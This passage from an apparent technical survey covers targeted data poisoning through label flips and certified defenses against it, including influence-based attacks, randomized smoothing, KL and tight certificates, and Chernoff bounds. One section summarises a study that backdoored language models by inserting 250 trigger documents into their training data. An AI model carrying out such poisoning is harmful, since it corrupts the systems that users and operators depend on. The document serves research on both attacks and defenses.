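In least-squares regression, the fitted score at the target is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. The effect of flipping one label therefore doesn't depend on which others are flipped, so starting with the labels that contribute most to the prediction gives the exact minimum number of flips, m. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends this property to certain very wide neural networks. In logistic regression and ordinary neural networks, each flip changes the parameters and therefore the effect of the next flip.

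The errors this can cause are best documented for attacks that remove examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that ranking by influence can miss the most influential examples even in linear regression, partly because the influence formula ignores leverage, a number h between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example pulls the fit toward itself. The true effect of removing an example is 1/(1 − h) times the estimate, so removing an outlier with leverage 0.8 has five times the estimated effect.

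Correcting for leverage isn't enough, because the effect of removing several examples isn't the sum of their individual effects. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing them all has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For three copies with leverage 0.3 each, the joint effect is 21 times the individual effect. A ranking by individual effect can place all three far down the list without reflecting their joint effect. Hu and colleagues found that recalculating the ranking after each removal recovers some of these joint effects in regression, classification and neural networks. This supports the repeated recalculation in the Dogfish attack.

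Picking examples one at a time doesn't guarantee the best set. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which one point, A, has the largest effect on its own, but the best three to remove don't include A. A program that picks A first and can't drop it later will miss them. For the slope of a regression on one variable, they give an algorithm that provably finds the best set. The effect of removing a set is a ratio. Each removed example adds a direct contribution w to the numerator and subtracts an amount c from the denominator. The algorithm scores every example as w + ηc, takes the k highest, sets η to the effect of removing those k, and repeats until the set stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the data set.

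Unlike removing examples, flipping labels leaves the features the learner sees unchanged. In linear regression the weights therefore stay fixed, so these results don't show that a flip search goes wrong there. They are a reason for caution with logistic regression and neural networks, but we can't infer from them how far a flip search will typically miss.

### Predicted attacks that fail on retraining

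*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) applied influence functions to label flips in text and loan classification. Its algorithm estimates how much each flip would change the predicted probability, sorts the flips by that estimate, and adds up the estimated changes until the probability crosses 50%. It doesn't recalculate the estimates after each flip, so it takes only 19 to 300 milliseconds per test example on a laptop processor.

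Retraining with the suggested flips changed the prediction for 87% of the sets found on a hate speech data set, about 72% on film reviews, and only about half on graded essays. A set gives an upper bound on the number of flips needed only once retraining confirms that it changes the prediction. On the loan data, the algorithm found no set for 39% of test cases, but this does not show that those predictions are robust.

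The paper's abstract says that relabeling fewer than 2% of training points "can always flip a prediction," but its results show only that this is often possible. The hate speech data has 9,632 training messages, so 2% is about 190 labels, and many predictions needed fewer. In one demonstration, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 1,000 training messages, and the model then flagged "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Correcting one of those 1,000 labels reversed that prediction.

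Some predictions made with near certainty changed after a few flips, so the number of flips also provides information beyond the model's confidence. When the researchers raised the share of randomly wrong training labels from zero to 30%, the sets of flips needed to change predictions became clearly smaller while accuracy barely fell. An operator who monitors only accuracy would therefore not notice that predictions had become easier to attack. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) likewise found that the number of removals needed is related to confidence but not determined by it.

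### Wrongly labeled copies of the target

Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of learner on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using all 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. For nearest-neighbor learners, they could compute the exact robustness to replacement from the votes. This robustness rose almost in proportion to K, the number of neighbors that vote, while accuracy on clean data fell slightly. With large K, accuracy was still around 80% when the attacker could replace 100 training images for each test image. Withstanding that many replacements takes more than 200 neighbors under the half-the-lead rule, because the lead can't exceed the number of neighbors.

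The other learners were logistic regression, a two-layer perceptron (a plain neural network), a two-layer convolutional network (which detects local patterns in an image), and AlexNet (a larger convolutional network). No efficient attack on these learners is provably the best, so Gao and colleagues used a simple one. They added b copies of the target image to the training set, all with the model's second most likely label for that image. The networks were more accurate on clean data but less robust to this attack, while nearest neighbors with large K kept a high accuracy. The paper plots these results without stating percentages.

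Gao and colleagues suggest that models which "memorize" their data may be more vulnerable. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways and nobody measured how much each one memorized. The attack also favors the less flexible models. To fit 100 mislabeled copies among 60,000 images, a model has to change its predictions only near a single point. A neural network can do that, but logistic regression has to move a flat boundary that the rest of the data hold in place. An attacker who flipped labels all along that boundary, as in Gao and colleagues' constructions for half-spaces, might do much better against it. Because the curves come from one attack, they give only upper bounds on each learner's robustness, and the order of those bounds may not match the order of the learners' actual robustness.

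They also tested two standard remedies for overfitting on the two-layer perceptron: dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. Both improved accuracy without an attack but made the network do worse under attack. This suggests that memorization is not the cause of the vulnerability, since one would then expect remedies against it to help. The result fits better with the broader observation that more accurate models are easier to attack, but it comes from one data set and one type of attack. A more direct test would keep the architecture fixed, vary how closely the network fits its training images, and attack each version in several ways.

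### Altered images with correct labels

Gao and colleagues allowed wrong labels because this makes attacks stronger. Most earlier experiments on targeted poisoning of neural networks used clean-label attacks, which alter only the features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single altered image could control the prediction for a chosen test image when the victim reused a pretrained network for a new task (transfer learning). When the victim trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 altered images and "watermarking", which blends a faint copy of the target into each of them. *MetaPoison* (2020) then claimed the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random starting weights.

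These are counts of altered images, not of label flips, so they don't bound m.

### Which test examples are easiest to change

Studies of targeted poisoning usually pick test examples at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that success varies widely around that average. They took 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to make a network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. Their method, gradient matching, alters training images so that learning from them pushes the network toward the wrong answer on the target. With 1% of the training images altered, the attacks succeeded in 79% of runs on average. They succeeded every time for 59% of the 900 combinations of image and class, but in fewer than 40% of runs for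 17% of the combinations.

Each combination had eight runs with different starting weights, so a success rate between 0% and 100% means the target changed class in some runs but not others. An attack that works in three of the eight runs gives an upper bound on the number of changes needed in those three runs only.

To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often and 94% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least often. Part of this gap may be artificial, because a network often misclassifies images in the second group without any attack and sometimes already gives the answer the attacker wants. In a later analysis, the researchers excluded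 1,135 such cases out of 9,000.

The difference between the two groups grows as the budget shrinks. For images of dogs, the success rates were:

| Share of training images altered | Number altered | Most consistently classified dogs | Least consistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

These comparisons use the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, so consistency accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For a second attack, bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51, and consistency accounted for about 26% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, consistency did not predict success reliably, and in one test the least consistent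 images were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

The network's final confidence did not predict the success rate either. In one comparison, the success rate was 47% for a group of airplanes with an average confidence of 99.85%, and 91% for another group with an average of 99.99%. This agrees with the text experiments, where a few flips could reverse a nearly certain prediction.

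Xu and colleagues find that, within one type of model, the images that are easiest to classify tend to be the hardest to attack. This is compatible with the suggestion that accurate models are more vulnerable, which comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of different models. A network may be easier to attack than logistic regression on most images and still be hardest to attack on the images it learns most easily.

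Xu and colleagues also compute a "poison budget lower bound" by taking a clean network, finding the smallest single training step that would make it misclassify the target, and calculating the least poison needed to reach the resulting parameters. This number can help predict which attacks will be difficult, but it does not certify that smaller attacks fail, because an attacker can aim for any parameters that misclassify the target, and some of those may take less poison to reach.

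### A number of examples or a share of them

The dog experiments can't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of examples or a certain share, because the training set was always the same size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and inserted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text but only 0.00016% of the largest models', because the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text. It failed with 100 documents. When they fine-tuned a finished model on a smaller data set, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their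 share.

These attacks are backdoors, so the result may not apply to a single unaltered test example. A trigger phrase is rare in clean data, so more clean text adds few examples that contradict the poisoned ones. But an ordinary spam message resembles other spam, and a larger training set will usually contain more correctly labeled messages like it.

Whether that extra data helps depends on the learner. If a two-class filter uses five neighbors, three label flips are enough to change any prediction, whether it has a thousand training messages or a million. If it uses the nearest 1% of the training set, the number of flips needed to change a unanimous prediction grows in proportion to the data, from 5 with a thousand messages to 5,000 with a million.

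## Deriving a guarantee from randomly flipped labels

Attacks give only upper bounds on the number of label flips needed to change a prediction. A certificate requires a proof that covers every set of flips within the budget, and for most learners nobody knows how to write one. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the learner with a majority vote over many runs, each with random noise added to the learner's input. The proof is about the vote and holds however the learner works inside. Researchers first used the method to protect image classifiers at test time, and the proof for training labels is similar.

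### Noise on a test image

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a method of publishing results from a database without exposing anyone's record. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

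P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and added noise inside the network so that its scores satisfy this inequality. When δ is zero, an attacker who changes one pixel can lower the top class's average score by a factor of at most e^ε and raise the runner-up's by at most the same factor. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top class's average score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's.

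This guarantee is valid but smaller than it needs to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one for Gaussian noise. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the ordinary classifier gives most often for the noisy copies. If there are two classes and the winner has a vote share of p, no change to the image shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On their brightness scale, a change of length 1 could move one pixel by 255 levels or 100 pixels by 25 levels each.

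The defender knows only that the classifier gives the winning class a share p of the votes around the original image, so the proof has to cover every classifier that fits this description. It is enough to check the one most vulnerable to the attack, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the winning class keeps its majority under that classifier, it also does under all the others. Cohen and colleagues find this worst case with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the most powerful test for telling two probability distributions apart.

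The bound is tight in the sense that nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. The network in use may well withstand larger changes, because it is probably not the most vulnerable classifier with that vote share.

### Treating the labels as the input

This argument doesn't require the noisy function to be a trained classifier, and Rosenfeld and colleagues restated it for any function with a yes-or-no output. In their general form, the majority vote stays the same whenever the distance between two noise distributions is within a limit that depends on p. For Gaussian noise, the distance is the length of the attacker's change divided by σ, and the limit is Φ⁻¹(p).

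They then chose a function that covers the whole process of training on a data set and predicting one test example. With the features and the test example held fixed, the only remaining input is the list of training labels. The smoothed learner works as follows:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q, where q is less than one half.
2. Train on the noisy labels and predict the test example.
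3. Do this for every possible pattern of flips, weight each prediction by the probability of its pattern, and return the class with the larger total. That total is the vote share p.

There are 2ⁿ patterns for n labels, so nobody carries out the third step literally. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a learner simple enough that they can bound p without retraining.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed learner. If a bank smooths its credit model to obtain certificates but makes its decisions with the ordinary model, those decisions have no guarantee. The smoothed learner must also redo any label-dependent choice of settings for each set of randomly flipped labels.

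In return, the proof makes no assumptions about the learner or where the data came from, so the certificate is valid for any learner, even if the received labels are already poisoned. The full vote counts every pattern of flips, so if the learner is deterministic, the result is a fixed function of the labels and there is no random seed for an attacker to exploit.

### From the vote share to a number of flips

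Suppose the attacker changes r labels, which changes the distribution of labels after the defender adds noise. Let μ be this distribution when the noise is added to the received labels, and ρ the distribution when it is added to the altered labels. The first certificate measures how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(ρ/μ) over data sets drawn from ρ.

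A single altered label contributes a fixed amount. Say it was 1 and the attacker made it 0. After the noise, it reads 1 with probability 1 − q under μ and with probability q under ρ. Its contribution to the divergence is

(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q) + q × log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) × log((1 − q)/q).

The noise acts on each label independently, so the contributions add up, and labels that the attacker left alone contribute nothing. The total is

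KL = r × (1 − 2q) × log((1 − q)/q).

With natural logarithms, each flip adds 1.76 to the KL divergence at q = 0.1, 0.34 at q = 0.3 and 0.08 at q = 0.4. The size of the training set doesn't enter the formula, although it may affect p.

The next step uses the data-processing inequality, which holds that no computation can increase the divergence between two distributions. Training and predicting is a computation that turns a noisy data set into one predicted label. The two distributions of predicted labels therefore can't differ by more than the noisy data sets do. To change the outcome, the attacker has to bring the winning class down from a share of p to one half or less. A tie is the nearest such outcome, and its divergence from the original vote is

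½ × log(½/p) + ½ × log(½/(1 − p)) = −½ × log(4p(1 − p)).

An attack whose total divergence is smaller than this can't succeed. Dividing by the cost of one flip gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

r = −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2 × (1 − 2q) × log((1 − q)/q)).

If p = 0.99 and q = 0.3, the limit is 1.61 and each flip costs 0.34, so the prediction survives any four flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the generic limit, −½ × log(4p(1 − p)), to *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). This limit has to hold for every pair of noise distributions with a given divergence, so it also covers attacks that are worse than any label flip.

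### The exact threshold for one flip

A sharper certificate uses the actual probabilities of the noisy labels. Suppose again that the attacker changes one label from 1 to 0. Before the attack, the noisy version of that label is 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q. The attack swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else about the noise. It therefore multiplies the probability of every noisy data set in which the label is 1 by q/(1 − q), and of every one in which it is 0 by (1 − q)/q.

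The most vulnerable learner, as with the image, is the one whose votes for the winning class lie where they lose the most weight. It predicts the winning class on the whole first group, which supplies 1 − q of the votes, and draws the remaining p − (1 − q) from the second. After the attack, the winning class has a share of

q + (p − (1 − q)) × (1 − q)/q.

This is more than one half, and the prediction survives, if

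p > (1 − q) + (½ − q) × q/(1 − q).

If p is 1 − q or less, the most vulnerable learner loses its majority. At q = 0.3, the threshold for certifying a single flip is 0.786, whereas the KL bound requires a vote share of at least 0.851. A prediction with p = 0.80 therefore gets a certified radius of one with this threshold and zero with the KL bound.

The condition is equivalent to 1 − p < q/(2(1 − q)). One flip can multiply the losing class's share by at most (1 − q)/q, so the condition keeps that share below one half afterwards.

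### Five labels by hand

We can check all of this on a training set of five identical examples, four labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The learner predicts the more common label, the test example is identical to the training examples, and q = 0.1.

There are 32 patterns of flips. The noisy data have a majority of 1s if at least three of the four original 1s keep their label, which has probability 0.948, or if exactly two keep it and the 0 flips to 1, which has probability 0.005. The probability of a majority of 1s is therefore p = 0.953.

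The KL limit for this vote share is 0.855, and each flip adds 1.758 to the divergence. The ratio is 0.49, which rounds down to a certified radius of zero. The tight bound certifies one flip at q = 0.1, because the vote share of 0.953 is just above the threshold of 0.944. Certifying two flips would require a vote share above 0.994.

We can also compute the effect of an attack directly here. Flipping one of the 1s leaves the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the vote share for class 1 falls to 0.775. Flipping a second lowers it to 0.225 and changes the prediction. The true radius of the smoothed learner is therefore one, and the tight certificate is exact in this case.

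The most vulnerable learner with the same initial vote share would have dropped to 0.573 after the first flip. It relies almost entirely on the one label the attacker changed, while a majority learner gives all five labels the same influence. The proof gives both learners the same guarantee because it uses only p.

### Why the tight bound covers about twice as many flips

The argument for one flip extends to any number. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, showed how to do this for noise that replaces discrete values at random. They sort the possible noisy inputs by how much more likely each is before the attack than after it, and assign the winning class to them in that order until its share reaches p. This gives the smallest share that the winning class could have after the attack. They also proved that this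 minimum depends only on how many values the attacker changes, not which ones. A defender can therefore compute one threshold for each r in advance and compare p with them.

The computation can be expensive. The method of Lee and colleagues sorts the noisy inputs into groups whose number grows with the square of the input size, which for the 13,007 labels of the ones-and-sevens data is on the order of 100 million. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, found that for binary values r + 1 groups are enough, whatever the input size. The values that the attacker left alone have the same distribution before and after the attack, so only the r disputed ones matter. What determines a group is the number j of disputed labels that the noise has flipped. Its probability before the attack is

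C(r, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(r−j),

where C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j labels out of r. After the attack, q and 1 − q trade places. A short program can produce the whole list of thresholds.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at q = 0.4, the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips as the KL formula for the same vote share. The factor is somewhat smaller for moderate vote shares. At p = 0.99, for example, the formula gives 19 flips and the tight bound gives 33. The factor approaches two as p approaches 1, where each further flip requires the losing class's share to shrink by about 15% under the KL bound but only about 8% under the tight bound.

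Their main algorithm nevertheless uses the KL formula. Applying the tight thresholds to the vote shares from such a system can give larger radii without changing the learner.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the noise changes a label with probability q and picks one of the other K − 1 classes at random. The particular label that the attacker chose then turns up by accident with probability q/(K − 1). Putting this in place of q in the calculation for one label gives a total divergence of

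KL = r × (1 − Kq/(K − 1)) × log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q),

and a certified radius, again rounded down, of

r = −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2 × (1 − Kq/(K − 1)) × log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q)).

For K = 2 this is the earlier formula. At the same noise level, each flip adds more to the KL divergence when there are more classes. With ten classes and q = 0.1, one flip adds 3.91, compared with 1.76 for two classes, because the noise now produces the attacker's label only 1.1% of the time. The noise can also go higher than one half, since a ten-class label becomes completely random only at q = 0.9.

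The limit in this formula protects an absolute majority. If the winning class has 45% of the votes and the other nine share the rest, it certifies nothing, even though the runner-up may be far behind. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) gives a KL limit that also uses the runner-up's share:

−log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²),

where p_A is the winner's share and p_B the runner-up's. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the expression reduces to −½ × log(4p(1 − p)). With more, the gain can be large. For shares of 60% and 10%, the limit rises from 0.020 to 0.236, enough to cover more than eleven times the divergence. The defender then needs an upper bound on every other class's share as well as a lower bound on the winner's, which Lee and colleagues describe as statistically challenging when the shares come from sampling.

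### Combining label noise with other kinds

The same framework can cover attackers who do more than flip labels if the defender also randomizes whatever else the attackers can change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) adds noise to the training labels, the training features and the test example, and trains on random subsamples of the data. It sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker changes, how far he moves the features and label of each, and how much he alters the test example.

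Sorting the noisy data sets by likelihood becomes impractical here because drawing k examples with replacement from a training set of n gives nᵏ possible samples, each with its own noise distribution. Rose and Oprea instead bound a divergence for each component and combine the bounds using general rules. The KL certificate works this way, but the method doesn't have to be as loose as KL. They point to the hockey-stick divergences, which characterize the tight certificates.

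For a chosen factor γ, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of ρ(S) − γ × μ(S) over all sets S of noisy inputs. If that value is δ, the losing class's share after the attack is at most γ × (1 − p) + δ. With γ = e^ε, this is the differential privacy inequality that Lecuyer and colleagues started from. In the five-label example, one flip at q = 0.1 gives γ = 9 and δ = 0. The losing class's share can then grow from 0.047 to at most 0.427, so the winner keeps at least 0.573, the same bound as in the likelihood argument. For more flips, the defender has to try several values of γ and keep the best bound.

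Rose and Oprea recover several earlier certificates exactly as special cases. But for their combined noise, the rule for subsampling gives only an upper bound on the divergence, so the resulting radius may be smaller than the best possible.

### How much noise to add

With more noise, each flip by the attacker changes the distribution of the noisy labels less, so the same vote share certifies more flips. By the KL formula, a vote share of 0.9999 certifies 2 flips at q = 0.1, 11 at q = 0.3 and 48 at q = 0.4. At q = 0.5 the attacker's flips would have no effect because every noisy label is a coin toss, but a learner can't learn anything from such labels.

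The vote share doesn't stay the same as the noise grows, however. The learner trains on worse labels, its predictions vary more from one pattern of flips to the next, and p falls. In the five-label example, the vote share falls faster than the thresholds do:

| Noise level q | Vote share p | p needed for one flip, tight bound | p needed for one flip, KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
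| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.993 |
| 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.950 |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| 0.4 | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.693 |

The tight bound certifies one flip only when q is below about 0.13, and the KL bound certifies none at any of these levels. A learner that averages over thousands of labels can tolerate much more noise before its vote share drops. The best q therefore depends on the learner and the data, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found experimentally.

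Noise can also reduce accuracy, because the majority vote may become wrong. For the Gaussian version on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. But σ = 1 had the highest certified accuracy, 12%, at the largest radius they list, 3.0.

Too little noise can make a guarantee require more samples than is feasible. At q = 0.0001, certifying ten flips with the tight bound requires the losing class's share to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the defender needs a mathematical bound on p, rather than an estimate from samples, and very precise arithmetic.

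If p were known exactly, very little noise would be ideal. The learner would then almost always train on the received labels, and its prediction would change only when the noise flipped a set of labels that would have worked as an attack. The smallest such set has m labels, so as q shrinks, the losing share shrinks in proportion to q^m. The tight threshold for m − 1 flips shrinks only in proportion to q^(m−1), so for a small enough q the certificate reaches m − 1, the true radius of the original learner. But computing p that precisely would reveal the size of the smallest successful attack, so it is at least as hard as finding m.

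## Computing the guarantee without retraining

The vote share p of a smoothed learner is an average over 2ⁿ patterns of label flips. The obvious way to estimate p is to draw some patterns at random, train a model on each, and count the votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a general procedure of this kind. It computes a bound on p that holds with a chosen probability, and returns no answer when the bound falls on the wrong side of one half. For label flips, the procedure can certify only small budgets, however quickly the models train.

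### How far sampling can go

Suppose an operator trains 100,000 models at q = 0.3, and all of them label a message as spam. That doesn't prove that p is 1. With a vote share of p, the chance of a unanimous result is p^100,000, so at 99.9% confidence the operator can rule out only the values of p that make this chance smaller than 0.001. The smallest value left is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 1 − 0.000069.

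The KL limit is then −½ × log(4 × 0.999931 × 0.000069) = 4.10. Each flip adds 0.339 to the KL divergence at this noise level, so the operator can certify 12 flips (4.10/0.339 = 12.1). The tight thresholds raise the number of certified flips to 21.

Training more models helps very little. Under the KL bound, each additional flip requires the losing share to be about half as large, which takes about twice as many models to establish. A million unanimous models certify 15 flips. To certify 500, the operator needs

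log(4p(1 − p)) ≤ −2 × 500 × 0.339 = −339,

so 1 − p can be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸. Nobody can establish that by counting votes. Yet Rosenfeld and colleagues certify 500 flips for most of their test images of ones and sevens at q = 0.3.

A sampled certificate can also be wrong. The 99.9% confidence level applies to each prediction separately, so among 10,000 predictions, up to ten bounds on p can be expected to fail. Rose and Oprea list several later defenses that train ensembles on random samples of the data. The same kind of limit applies to any of these that estimate vote shares from a finite number of models.

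### A score that is linear in the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the learner. Their Algorithm 1 starts with a fixed feature map h, which turns each input into k numbers, where k is smaller than n. The map must not depend on the training labels. For the ones and sevens, they trained a small network on the other eight digits and used it to compute 50 features per image. An operator can also learn features from the training inputs alone, since label flips don't change them.

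Only the ridge regression step uses the labels. It finds the coefficients β that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the scores h(x)β and the labels, coded 0 and 1, plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty λ keeps the fit stable when some features nearly duplicate others. The learner predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. With two classes, least squares is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier.

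The solution has a closed form. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per example, and I the identity matrix. For a test example x, define the weights

α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ.

The score is then αᵀy = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ. For a given λ, the program computes the weights once from the features and reuses them for every pattern of flips, so training on new labels requires only a single weighted sum.

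Once the weights are known, sampling 100,000 patterns for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. But even a unanimous result would certify only 12 flips. The linear score is useful mainly because it permits a mathematical bound on the losing vote.

The score has to be linear in the labels, but it can be a complicated function of the inputs. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares the method with a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, and attributes the smoothed classifier's lower accuracy to its linear model. Better features can narrow this accuracy gap, as can kernel regression, which replaces lists of features with a measure of similarity between examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label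 Poisoning* gives the weights for kernel regression as (Q + λI)⁻¹Q_t, where Q contains the similarities between training examples and Q_t their similarities to the test example. The rest of Algorithm 1 also works with these weights. The difficulty is the size of Q, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 training images.

### Bounding the losing vote

Let S be the score after the noise has flipped some labels, and suppose the learner predicts class 1. The losing votes come from the patterns with S ≤ ½. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(t(½ − S)) is at least 1 for those patterns and above 0 for all others. Its average is therefore at least as large as the losing share:

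P(S ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × E[e^(−tS)].

This is the Chernoff bound. S is a sum of independent terms, one per label, so the average on the right is a product of n factors. A training example with received label 1 contributes the factor

q + (1 − q) × e^(−tαᵢ),

and one with label 0 contributes

(1 − q) + q × e^(−tαᵢ).

The program can multiply n factors easily, whereas it could never add up 2ⁿ patterns.

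Every positive t gives a valid bound, and the program looks for the smallest. It works with the logarithm, F(t), which is t/2 plus the sum of the logarithms of the factors. F is convex, so a point where its slope is zero is the minimum. Newton's method finds that point by repeatedly replacing t with t − F′(t)/F″(t). Let sᵢ be the part of the i-th factor that contains a noisy label of 1, divided by the whole factor. Then

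F′(t) = ½ − Σ αᵢsᵢ and F″(t) = Σ αᵢ² × sᵢ × (1 − sᵢ).

If the method stops early, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, provided t has the right sign.

The bound on the losing share is B = e^(F(t*)), where t* minimizes F. The winning share p is therefore at least 1 − B, and the program uses 1 − B for p in the KL formula for the radius. If B is one half or more, it sets p to one half, which gives a radius of zero.

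When the learner predicts class 0, the losing votes have S ≥ ½, and the same expression bounds their share for negative t. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore minimize the expression over all t and use the sign of the minimizer, t*, to determine the prediction. The calculation is deterministic, so the certificate has no failure probability.

After a one-time matrix calculation, each test example requires about n × k multiplications for the weights and a few passes over the n labels for Newton's method. An ordinary prediction from a fitted linear model needs only k multiplications, so Rosenfeld and colleagues understate the difference when they describe the two as requiring roughly the same computation. For the ones and sevens, the certificate takes about 650,000 multiplications and the ordinary prediction takes 50. Certification is still fast, but the operator must keep the training labels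 and a matrix as large as the feature table for as long as the system issues certificates.

### Ten classes, two at a time

With K classes, each class has its own column of 0s and 1s and its own score, and the weights α are the same for all of them. To compare two classes, say 3 and 8 among handwritten digits, the program bounds the probability that the score for 3 falls below the score for 8. Each training image adds αᵢ to the difference if its noisy label is 3, subtracts αᵢ if it is 8, and has no effect otherwise. The factors in the Chernoff bound are:

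| Received label | Factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | (1 − q)e^(−tα) + (q/(K − 1))e^(tα) + q(K − 2)/(K − 1) |
| 8 | (q/(K − 1))e^(−tα) + (1 − q)e^(tα) + q(K − 2)/(K − 1) |
| any other digit | (q/(K − 1))(e^(−tα) + e^(tα)) + 1 − 2q/(K − 1) |

Ten classes make 45 pairs. The program returns the class that does best against its most dangerous rival.

A class can win every such comparison and still lose the vote. Suppose 3 always has the second-highest score, while 5, 8 and 9 each come first in a third of the noisy runs. Then 3 beats each of them in two thirds of the runs but never receives a vote. The bound for the worst pair therefore doesn't bound p. To certify the vote, an operator can add up the bounds against all nine rivals. This makes the losing share at most nine times as large and lowers the KL limit by at most 1.1, which at q = 0.1 reduces the guarantee by at most one flip.

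### The five labels again

In the earlier case of five identical training examples, four are labeled 1 and one is labeled 0. If each has a single feature equal to 1 and λ = 0, every weight is 1/5 and the score is the share of 1s. At q = 0.1, Newton's method gives t* = 8.5 and B = 0.315, so the Chernoff bound guarantees only p ≥ 0.685, while the true vote share is 0.953. With the tight threshold, the true share is just high enough to certify one flip, but the Chernoff guarantee is too low to certify any.

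The bound improves with more data. If the training set contains 200 copies of these five examples, F(t*) becomes 200 times as large, B falls to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the KL formula certifies 65 flips. An attacker would need about 300 flips to erase the 800-to-200 majority, so the certificate covers little more than a fifth of that number.

### The rule that the program runs

The smoothing theorem is about the majority vote, but the program predicts from the sign of t* without computing that vote. Since F is convex and its slope at t = 0 is ½ minus the mean of S, t* is positive exactly when the mean noisy score is above one half. The mean can be below one half even when most noisy scores are above it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, suppose a prediction depends on a single training label, which is 1 before noise is added and has a weight of 0.55. At q = 0.1, the noisy score is 0.55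 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Class 1 therefore wins the majority vote, but the mean is 0.495, so the program predicts class 0.

Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but argue that the guarantee remains valid because the program certifies zero flips in such cases. This argument holds for the labels the program received, because the mean and the majority agree whenever B is below one half. But a certificate must also cover the program's predictions from other labels. Suppose the program certifies 12 flips and an attacker makes 10. The majority vote can't have changed, but B may be above one half on the altered labels, so the program's answer could differ from the vote.

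The paper doesn't close this gap, but a short argument does. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any two distributions ρ and μ and any function g whose averages exist:

E_ρ[g] ≤ KL(ρ‖μ) + log E_μ[e^g].

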